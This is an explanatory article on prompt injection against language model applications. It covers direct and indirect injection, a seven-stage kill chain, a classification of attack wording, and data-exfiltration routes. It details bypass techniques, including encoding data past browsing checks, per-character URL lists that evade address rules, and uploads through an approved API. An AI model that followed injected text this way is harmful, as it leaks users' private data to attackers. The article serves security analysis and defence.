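# Prompt injection as the first step of larger attacks on language model applications

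## What is prompt injection, and what does it give an attacker?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker places instructions in the model's input so that it follows the attacker instead of the developer or the user. The instructions can be in plain English, and the attacker needs no password or malicious program. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack when it was little more than a way to make a translation tool print nonsense. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could put the instructions in a web page or an email, without direct access to the victim's software. The harm depends mostly on what the software around the model can do.

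### The parts of an application

An AI office assistant might read an employee's incoming email, search the company's documents, keep a memory from one day to the next and open web addresses. The language model inside it only produces text. Ordinary program code assembles the text that the model receives and acts on the text that it returns.

The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. It covers matters such as whom the assistant works for, what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. The code puts the system prompt into the context window, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces a response. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can draw only on this text, so the code keeps adding to it. In retrieval, the code searches a store of documents and adds the passages that match the question. Memory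 works in much the same way, but with notes saved from earlier sessions. Tools are functions that do things such as fetch the latest mail or open an address. The model calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, and the code carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. An agent is a model that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal.

Suppose the assistant acts under the employee's own account, with her permissions, so it can open only the files she can open. The mail server and the document store enforce those limits without involving the model.

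### How trusted and untrusted text become one sequence

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. Roughly the following happens:

1. The code starts a fresh context window with the system prompt and any notes from memory, and adds the employee's request.
2. The model writes a request for the email tool. The code fetches the messages and pastes them in below everything else, including those from strangers.
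3. The code labels each part with a role tag, a short marker that identifies what follows as system, user or tool text.
4. A tokeniser cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The role tags become tokens too.
5. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, one token joins the end of the sequence, and the calculation starts again.

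The model only computes P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), the probability of the next token given the tokens so far. The tokens so far include both the developer's rules and a stranger's email, and the only trace of their origin is the tags, which are themselves tokens in the same list.

Providers train their models to rank the tags, with the system prompt above the user and tool output at the bottom, as information to use but never obey. The model picks up this tendency from examples, and no separate mechanism checks it. The training clearly has some effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an ordinary injection hidden in a web page that an agent had to summarise succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models tested, and in 26% against the remaining one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a short essay,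 therefore goes too far in inferring that a malicious instruction in a harmless-looking document carries the same authority as a system command.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation of instructions from data for models that answer a single request, and gave a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. Ye and colleagues studied internal activations instead. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took real users' messages from 200 conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, the classifier should have identified it as tool output. Instead, it gave "user"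 an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%. The models internally represented text that reads like a user's request as user text, even when it was tagged as tool output.

The same measure tracked how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send away a file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the framing around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers think models resist injections largely by recognising familiar attacks, so a new phrasing has a fair chance of working. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

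### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites. A careless program builds a database query in SQL by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can add a command, which the database then runs. Tools built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, joined a fixed prompt to the user's text in the same way. Riley Goodside, whose examples led to Willison's post, used a fixed prompt that told the model to translate the text below it into French. That text told the model to ignore the task and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt.

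Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure first, so the text can only fill the blank, and the database treats a name that looks like a command as a name. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 variant with two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. Within days, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

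The analogy therefore explains the mistake but is a poor guide to the remedy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection expect the same kind of fix. He points out that a model only ever predicts the next token, without separating instructions from data. He prefers to speak of a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that their owners will have to manage a residual risk.

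*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the essay of the same name, adds that a database treats the same malicious SQL input the same way every time, whereas an injected sentence may work on one attempt and fail on the next. SQL injection can let an attacker run code as the database server, as David C notes, so the paper slightly overstates the difference when it says that SQL injection stays within the database while prompt injection can reach anything the application can touch.

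### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instructions into the application, and the victim is whoever built or runs the service. In an early case, a recruitment start-up ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Willison collected examples of strangers making the bot reveal its initial instructions and publish a threat against the president.

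In indirect injection, the attacker writes something that the application will later read, and the user becomes the victim. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023, when companies were just starting to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. Their main test target, which was similar to the office assistant, was a chat application on GPT-4 that could search, read the page the user had open, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. It used mock-ups in place of real services. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in the code of a page that the user had open. The instructions were invisible to a reader but steered the chatbot's answers.

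Greshake and colleagues list several places where an attacker can put instructions: web pages that a search will turn up, emails sent straight to the target, and images, for models that can read them. They also describe a user who copies text from a website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions inside it. This belongs with indirect injection because the user is the victim, even though she enters the text herself. Brodt and colleagues observe that a single poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a target.

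Email is the obvious route for attacking the office assistant, because anyone who knows the employee's address can put text into the context window. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and their AI assistants.

### How injection differs from jailbreaking

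A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what it was trained or told to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and Willison (2024) objected to this. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection targets an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's safety filters.

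A Connecticut court case involved an attempted prompt injection without a jailbreak. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes how a man representing himself hid text in his filings that instructed any AI system reading them to side with him. Any model will write a favourable summary of a motion on request, so there was no refusal to overcome. The attempt failed. The state's courts do not use AI to review filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading it on paper, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He also took away the man's right to file electronically. 404 Media later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that ChatGPT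 ruled against the motion and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden instructions and ignored them.

In a jailbreak alone, a user might get a general chatbot to give bomb-making instructions by framing the request as role-play. The user overcomes the model's training but does not take over anyone else's task or data.

The Bing Chat tests combined prompt injection with jailbreaking. In early 2023, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but such text worked when Greshake and colleagues put it where the chatbot would read it indirectly. The injection got the text past a filter that checked only what the user typed, and the jailbreak then affected the model as usual.

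Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of threats, from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This makes some sense, since even a general chatbot has a system prompt that the user's words can conflict with. But the distinction still matters to defenders, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against an attacker's instruction to open a document or fetch a web page, which the model routinely does for legitimate users.

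### What the attacker gains

A successful injection lets the attacker influence what the application does next, within the permissions the application already has. It does not give the attacker a password or disable the access rules on the document store. David C's rule of thumb for designers is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools.

Applying the rule to the office assistant gives different results as the assistant gains capabilities. If it can only summarise email, a hidden instruction in a message can falsify the summary, for instance by leaving out a warning or describing an unpaid invoice as approved. No data leaves the company, but the employee may act on the false summary using her own permissions. Greshake and colleagues used hidden instructions to make Bing Chat give wrong summaries of search results. In another test, they injected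 the goal of learning the user's real name without arousing suspicion. With a researcher playing the user, Bing Chat asked friendly questions about his work until he gave a name, then urged him to follow a link that contained it.

If the office assistant regains its document search, an injection can pull confidential files into the context window, but the attacker still cannot see them. If the assistant can also open web addresses, the injection can make it send data from those files to a website the attacker runs by including the data in the address it requests. According to Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, an application is open to data theft if it has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant now meets all three conditions, as did Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak. *Mitigating The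 Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that a single email could make Copilot leak sensitive data even if the user never opened the email, and that the flaw has since been remedied.

An agent's permissions to change things matter as much as its permissions to read them. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* relays an account from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point about a firm that used agents to read its security logs. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, which the logs recorded. An agent read the instruction and stopped logging the attackers' activity for a while. This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed company, but the mechanism requires only an agent with permission to alter the logging.

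The limit also helps the defender. If the employee cannot open the payroll files, an assistant that acts under her account cannot open them either, even if the attacker fully controls the model. An assistant that runs under a shared account with access to everything has no such protection. Permissions determine only the most an attacker could do, and getting close to that usually takes further steps after the injection. Brodt and colleagues therefore count injection as only the first of seven stages in a kill chain, a model of an attack as a series of steps that a defender may interrupt at any point.

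## Why is an injection often only the first stage of an attack?

An injection changes what the model writes next. To steal a file or keep control of an assistant, the attacker needs that output to trigger further actions, such as a document search, a saved note or a web request. Security analysts have long divided malware attacks into stages, and the defence company Lockheed Martin published a widely used framework for doing so, the Cyber Kill Chain, in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapted it to language models. They use the word "promptware" for any text, image or audio input meant to make a model misuse the permissions of the application around it.

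The paper's seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. An earlier version had five, because it left out reconnaissance and treated command and control as an advanced form of persistence.

### The seven stages in an office assistant

Suppose a stranger emails the employee an invoice that contains hidden instructions, and she asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. Initial access means only that the stranger's text has entered the context window. Brodt and colleagues say this access is enough by itself if the instructions ask only for things the model would do anyway.

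If the model would refuse the injected instructions, the attacker has to jailbreak it, which this scheme calls privilege escalation. That stage also includes getting around restrictions in the application's code. For example, some developers limit which tools an assistant can use in a response that draws on untrusted text. The attacker can avoid this limit by telling the assistant, in the email, to wait and act when the employee next types "thanks". The tool call then follows a harmless message from the employee.

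An attacker may not know what the assistant can access. In the reconnaissance stage, the injected instructions make the model work out from its own context which tools, files and memory are available, and choose the next step accordingly. Ordinary hackers usually scout a target before they break in, but here the victim's model does the scouting after the injection. An attacker who targets one known product can plan every step in advance and skip this stage.

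Persistence means that the instructions last beyond one response. The assistant might save them as a note in its memory, which the code adds to every new context window. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-independent persistence. In the weaker, retrieval-dependent form, the email stays in the mailbox and takes effect again whenever a search retrieves it. Whether that happens depends on what the employee asks about, and newer messages may push the email down the results.

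A saved note could also tell the assistant to check a web page every morning and follow any instructions it finds there. The attacker can then issue new orders by editing the page, which makes the page a command-and-control channel. Brodt and colleagues say the command-and-control stage requires both persistence and an application that fetches untrusted material from the internet, though no other stage depends on this one.

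If the assistant drafts replies, it may copy the hidden instructions into a message to a colleague, whose own assistant then reads them. This is called lateral movement, and it lets one injection reach many victims. The term also covers movement within a single device, such as when a phone assistant opens another app.

Finally, the assistant does what the attacker wanted, a stage called the action on objective. It might search for a contract and send its text out in a web address. If the assistant can run programs, the attacker's code may begin a separate, conventional intrusion.

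An attack needs only initial access and the action on objective. The email could tell the assistant to find the contract and send it out immediately, without a jailbreak, a saved note or a second victim. Removing the assistant's memory would prevent the saved note and the daily orders, but not this immediate theft. The model is therefore closer to a list of things an attacker may be able to do after getting in than to the chain its name suggests.

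### The evidence from 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 published incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, recording which stages appeared in each.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages | Persistence | Command and control | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 8 |

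No case had more than five stages, and only one involved reconnaissance. Even the two attacks that Brodt and colleagues used as examples in their essay, a poisoned calendar invitation and an email worm, had neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

The paper's totals are inconsistent, though not in ways that change the overall pattern. The abstract gives the number of attacks that reached four stages as at least 21, the introduction gives 15, and the table of stage counts adds up to 22. The case-by-case table also gives 22, so that is probably the right figure, and 15 is the number for the last period alone. For 2024, the text gives both five and six as the number of cases of persistence, and it mentions two five-stage attacks where the table has three.

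The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Brodt and colleagues picked them, and many are demonstrations by researchers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger produced 12 of the 36. Ben Nassi, who co-authored the kill chain, also co-wrote three of the nine five-stage studies, including the only one with reconnaissance. Researchers gain little by showing again that an assistant can leak data, but an attack that also survives in memory or spreads to other users is new. Published chains could therefore grow longer even if criminals kept to short ones.

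Early targets were mostly chatbots, while later ones included assistants that control a phone and coding tools that run programs. An attacker can't save instructions in an application that has no memory. Some of the increase therefore reflects new features rather than more ambitious attackers, but companies that deploy those features still take on the risk.

The zero for 2023 is based on only three cases. One is the paper by Greshake and colleagues, which the table scores as a single three-stage attack. That paper's list of threats already included persistence, worm-like spread and remote control, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how researchers classify prompt injections. The table gives the paper one row even though it covers many attacks, which makes 2023 look simpler than it was.

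The scoring also inflates the number of stages. In the Brodt and colleagues table, 33 of the 36 cases have an entry for privilege escalation. Ten of those entries read "instruction override", but every prompt injection overrides the developer's or user's instructions by definition. For EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the entry only describes how Copilot mixed the retrieved email into its context. Without the privilege escalation column, the number of attacks that reach four stages falls from 22 to nine. Those nine are 3 of the 12 cases in 2024 and 6 of the 21 in the last period, so the share rises only slightly, from 25% to 29%.

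The persistence category has a similar weakness. Nine of its 17 entries are retrieval-dependent, meaning that a poisoned email, document or ticket stayed in a store until the application fetched it. In EchoLeak, the injection also got in this way, so the same email counts as both initial access and persistence. The persistence label suits the email worm better, because its message can take effect again each time the assistant drafts a reply. In four of the 11 lateral movement entries, an agent used permissions it already had, for instance to open another app, and the instructions did not spread to a new victim.

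Command and control appears only in an attack on ChatGPT in October 2024 and one on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. The Copilot case also weakens the rule that this stage requires persistence. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as a foothold across sessions, but they say this attack persisted within a single session, during which Copilot kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server. In several other cases, the injection led to code execution, and ordinary malware then provided remote control.

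The cases show that these stages are possible in real products. In six cases, the attacker's instructions persisted without depending on retrieval. The cases provide much weaker evidence of how fast attacks are becoming more complex, and no evidence of how often criminals carry them out.

### Is jailbreaking privilege escalation?

In ordinary computer security, attackers escalate their privileges when they gain rights they did not have before. Brodt and colleagues compare jailbreaking to moving from a standard user account to an administrator account, but they define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities it was trained to withhold. A jailbreak changes that willingness without changing the access rights on a company's files.

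Many attacks need no jailbreak, and Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access can be enough. But in the earlier version of their paper, they also called a successful jailbreak "the key to enabling" persistence, lateral movement and the attacker's final goals, which cannot be true of every attack.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates two meanings of privilege escalation. In alignment bypass, the attack overcomes the model's refusal training or its system prompt. In capability abuse, the attack makes the agent misuse tools it already has permission to use. An attack may involve one, both or neither. McHugh puts EchoLeak mainly under capability abuse, because Copilot already had access to the data it leaked.

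Some entries in the kill chain table do fit the traditional name. Damianakis and Psounis describe an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which the injection made the agent turn on a setting that approved its actions automatically, which allowed it to execute code. This gave the agent more freedom than it had at the start, and the attacker did not have to extract any forbidden content from the model.

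*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) bases its definition on access rights. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent opens a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the example given, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent with administrative rights for everyone's salary, and the agent gives her the list. An office assistant that runs under the employee's own account cannot give her the list, because it has the same access rights she does.

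The stranger who sent the email, however, had no right to open anything. By steering the assistant, the stranger can use the employee's access, with or without a jailbreak. David C's broader use of "confused deputy" covers this case. Whether an attack counts as escalation therefore depends partly on whether the access gained is compared with the user's or the attacker's own.

An injected instruction can also gain authority during an attack, even if no file permission changes. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examines this in the program code around coding agents. That code can hand part of a task to a subagent, another agent with its own context. Suppose the main agent follows an instruction in a project file to delegate a task. The instruction arrived as tool output, which should have the lowest authority, but the subagent receives it as a user's request. The paper calls this change instruction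 privilege escalation and describes similar routes through scheduled tasks and persistent goals.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines escalation more broadly, as any action an agent takes independently outside a specified set. It lists direct and indirect injection among the causes. On this view, the escalation is the harmful action itself, so it is not a separate stage between the injection and the harm.

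The kill chain gives a single label to attacks that overcome different defenses, so an analyst should record whether the attack overcame the model's training, a rule in the application's code, the ranking of instructions or an access restriction. Better refusal training would not have stopped an agent from passing a stranger's request to a subagent, or from using an administrator's account on behalf of someone without access.

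### Classifying the wording instead

The kill chain treats every injection as initial access, no matter how the attacker phrased it. PIAtlas, a classification Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, covers only the phrasing, not how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted, how the attacker found the wording or what happened afterwards.

Damianakis and Psounis start from a fixed request, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They then ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply, and arrive at six classes:

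- Instruction manipulation changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
- Structural spoofing fakes the source of the text, for example with a false role tag.
- Obfuscation disguises the words, perhaps by encoding them.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as a claim to be the user's boss.
- Scenario framing places the request in a story, a game or a special mode.
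- Output coercion dictates the form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal.

Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks into six classes, and one attack can combine several. They compared their scheme with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, including the kill chain, and found none that required a seventh class. They did the comparison themselves and call the six classes a working approximation.

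To see which classes occur in practice, they merged 20 public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack texts and had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 of them. The first author labelled 300 without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets agreed closely, but no second person checked his work.

The labels revealed gaps in the tests researchers use to evaluate defences. Several common agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, contained only two to four of the six classes. Damianakis and Psounis also sampled LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could revise their attempts. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of those texts (about 63% after correcting for labelling errors) but in only 5% of the benchmark texts, and structural spoofing appeared in 76% against 35%. The comparison relies on one competition, but it is a good reason not to treat a high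 score on AgentDojo, which has no scenario framing, as evidence of protection against prompt injection in general.

The wording of an injection explains less about the incidents that companies and researchers have disclosed. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 of these incidents and found instruction manipulation in all of them, but no more than three classes in any one. In many, the clever part was how the attacker delivered the injection, such as in a comment that the model could read but a human reviewer could not see.

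The two schemes record different features of EchoLeak. PIAtlas focuses on how the attackers worded their instructions. They addressed them to the human recipient and phrased them as routine steps, so a filter looking for commands to an AI missed them. The kill chain table records the sequence, in which a malicious email was later retrieved and led to data theft without a click. Neither scheme has a category for the route by which the data left. McHugh includes one, called the return channel, among seven components for describing an attack, because he wants analysts to be able to group incidents that use the same method with different wording.

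A team testing a filter can use PIAtlas to check whether its examples cover more than a few kinds of phrasing. The kill chain is more useful for reviewing an application's design. A reviewer can ask what the assistant's memory, web access and permissions would let an attacker do after an injection, without predicting how the attacker will word it.

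## How does an injected instruction get private data out?

The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's (2025) name for the three conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He advises people never to give one agent all three.

### The lethal trifecta in the office assistant

The office assistant meets all three conditions, so a stranger's email can make it send out the text of a contract. The developer can prevent this theft by removing any one of them, though each is broader than it first appears.

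Disconnecting the mailbox would still leave the assistant reading untrusted text, because every web page it opens comes from an outsider, as does a supplier's PDF in the document store. If the developer shuts out all three sources, the attacker has nowhere to put the instruction.

Alternatively, the developer could let the assistant read strangers' mail and browse the web but give it no access to private data. The model might still obey the email, but it would have no contract to send. The mailbox, saved notes and current conversation are also private data, so an assistant without document search can still leak a lot. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to passwords and keys, arguing that nobody can steal them through an agent if they never enter its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

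The developer could also let the assistant keep its access to the mail and the documents but stop it from sending anything out. The developer would then also have to deal with links in the assistant's answers, because an employee who clicks a link containing the contract's text sends that text out herself.

Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of theft in AI products between April 2023 and June 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route out. Blocking access to the private data instead would make some products useless, such as an email assistant that could not read email. But a vendor's fix covers only its own product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models, lets users combine tools from different makers, and a user can easily recreate the three conditions without any vendor noticing.

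### Images and link previews

Data can leave in a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and commonly records it in a log. The attacker can then get the data by reading the log, even if the website sends nothing useful back.

Chat windows make such requests automatically when an answer contains an image. The model writes the image's address in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and the user's browser fetches the image to display it. Willison calls stealing data this way Markdown exfiltration.

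EchoLeak, the now-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, belongs to this group. According to *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security company Radware on a later attack, EchoLeak leaked data when the agent displayed attacker-controlled content, such as an image, in the user's interface.

Microsoft had dealt with the same kind of leak two years earlier in another product. Johann Rehberger recounts in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, that he reported it to Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft blocked image loading in Bing Chat that May. In December, OpenAI added an address check to ChatGPT, but the macOS and iOS apps lacked it for a time. A company has to block this kind of leak in every product and app that displays a model's answers.

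Link previews can leak data in much the same way. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app fetches the page to show a short preview. The security company PromptArmor points out that an agent replying through such an app can leak data as soon as it posts a link, before anyone clicks it. The company found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram.

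### Tool calls

An agent with a browsing tool can request the web address itself, without displaying anything to the user. Radware's researchers did this in ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends several minutes gathering material for a report. They connected the agent to a Gmail account, where a hidden instruction in an email made it look up an employee's name and address in the mailbox and request a web address on the researchers' server that included them.

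In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's computers, so no traffic crossed the company's network. The employee also saw no sign of the leak. When an image is used instead, the employee's own browser makes the request, and her company's network filters might block it. OpenAI already restricted the sites from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open.

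A tool call can also bring the attacker's next orders back in, as in Reprompt, the January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot.

### Writing where the attacker can read

An agent can leak data without contacting the attacker's server by copying it somewhere the attacker can already read. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. Anyone can file an issue, a public bug report, on a public project, so an attacker can file one that contains instructions. The agent reads the issue, follows the instructions and copies data from the user's private projects into a pull request, a proposed code change that the attacker can see. A rule against contacting unknown websites would not stop this theft, because all the traffic goes to GitHub.

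In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported a similar flaw in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked about her schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event. In many company set-ups, the attacker could read that event. Google has fixed the flaw.

An attacker can use shared documents, tickets and chat channels in the same way. The office assistant's developer would have to work out who can read each thing the assistant can write, which is harder than listing the websites it can contact.

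### Uploads through a permitted service

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, can run programs in a sandbox that connects only to a short list of approved sites. The list included Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their software. Its Files API stores files in the account of whoever supplies the API key. An attacker who put their own key in the injected instructions could make Claude upload the victim's data to the attacker's account. The sandbox checked the destination and allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on the approved list.

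In *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, a report from Oasis Security, Luz (2026) combined this upload with two other flaws. The victim searched Google for Claude and clicked an advertisement that displayed Anthropic's real web address. A flaw in the site sent her to a new chat with a harmless-looking request already typed in. The request also contained instructions that the text box did not show. When she pressed Enter, Claude searched her earlier conversations for sensitive material, saved what it found to a file and uploaded the file.

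The attack needed no connected mailbox or added tools, because an ordinary chat with a memory of past conversations already held private data. Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen text to the attacker's account as a prompt, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their API keys. The attacker could, however, get the contents of an uploaded file by asking Claude to read it out, although the file could not be downloaded directly.

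Others had found the upload route earlier. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes reporting it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but confirmed five days later that such flaws were in scope. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same theft in Anthropic's office agent, two days after the agent's release.

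Anthropic has fixed the chain one part at a time. It had already fixed the hidden text when Luz published *Claudy Day* in March 2026. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* later reported that Anthropic had also fixed the forwarding trick. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic added a proxy for Cowork that checks outgoing traffic and accepts only the current session's key, so an attacker's key no longer works. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) still listed the upload flaw in Claude.ai as "being addressed" when Oasis updated the page in May 2026.

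Approving a destination therefore gives an attacker every function available there, including ones nobody considered when approving it. OpenAI gives a related reason for not relying on lists of trusted sites: many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a request can begin at an approved address and end at the attacker's.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The Radware team needed several attempts to make ShadowLeak work. Deep Research refused plain requests to send personal details to an outside address. When the researchers disguised the request, the agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Later wording got it to open the address, but it sometimes left out the data. The attack became reliable only when the instructions told the agent to encode the details first, supposedly for security. According to Radware, the model readily did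 the encoding, and the checks on the browsing tool then received only a harmless-looking string.

Radware claims a 100% success rate for the final version but does not say how many times it ran the test. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from changing web addresses, even when told to. ChatGPT could still open an address exactly as it found it, but it could no longer write a name or a contract into the address, as ShadowLeak and the image attacks required.

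Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around the rule. The new email contained a list of complete addresses on the attacker's site, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The instructions told ChatGPT to find the sensitive text and open the address for each character in order. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. The attacker read the text from the order of the requests in the server's log. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

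In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to conversations, and an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't seen the address, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning.

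But the choice between two public addresses can still reveal something. The blog Embrace The Red notes that any large website probably has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its paper on the defence. The blog still describes the rule as a significant improvement.

The same weakness turned up in Claude in July 2026. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched, so Claude could not build an address out of private data and open it. Willison (2026) recounts how Ayush Paul built a site that told Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through the site's links letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally,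 stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information. ZombieAgent used 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, which makes 37 options:

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits per request.

The attacker sends one request per character, so a six-digit login code takes six requests. A contract of 20,000 characters takes 20,000 requests, which would be slow and easy to notice. Before the ban on altering addresses, a single request could carry a long passage. The ban therefore made stealing documents much harder but did almost nothing to protect short secrets.

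Spelling out a six-digit code takes six requests, one per digit, and uses only ten of the 37 addresses. In theory, four requests are enough if the attacker uses all 37, because four requests allow about 1.87 million sequences (37⁴) and there are only a million possible codes. Three requests allow only 50,653. Embrace The Red suggests that an attacker could also prepare thousands of addresses and teach the model what each one means. With 1,000 addresses, two requests could identify the code.

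If a model makes k requests, each to one of N addresses, its choice of addresses can reveal at most k × log₂ N bits. Rules on the form of an address stop the model from writing data into it, but they don't limit k, and the attacker can still make N large. The developer therefore also needs to cap the number of requests.

Embrace The Red proposes storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. This would disrupt the simplest scheme, which uses one address per character, because a code such as 771204 needs the address for 7 twice. Radware had already built a version with a separate address for each character in each position, to keep the characters in order. That version never needs to repeat an address, so the proposal would not stop it. A cap on all requests to unfamiliar sites would work better.

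Some data can leak even under a tight cap. If an agent may make only three such requests, an attacker who receives three digits of the code has 1,000 possibilities left, too many for a login page that locks after a few wrong guesses. But a single request can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company plans to accept an offer. To protect a secret that small, the developer has to prevent any agent with access to it from contacting outsiders at all.

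### Why agents withheld passwords but leaked other data

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) measured how often agents give away data they have seen while working. The tests used the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark, which has a fictitious bank, 11 tools and 16 tasks that a customer might request. The data that the tools returned contained an injected instruction to email personal details to an outsider. The study is from June 2025 and covers models that companies have since replaced, so its success rates are weak evidence about current products.

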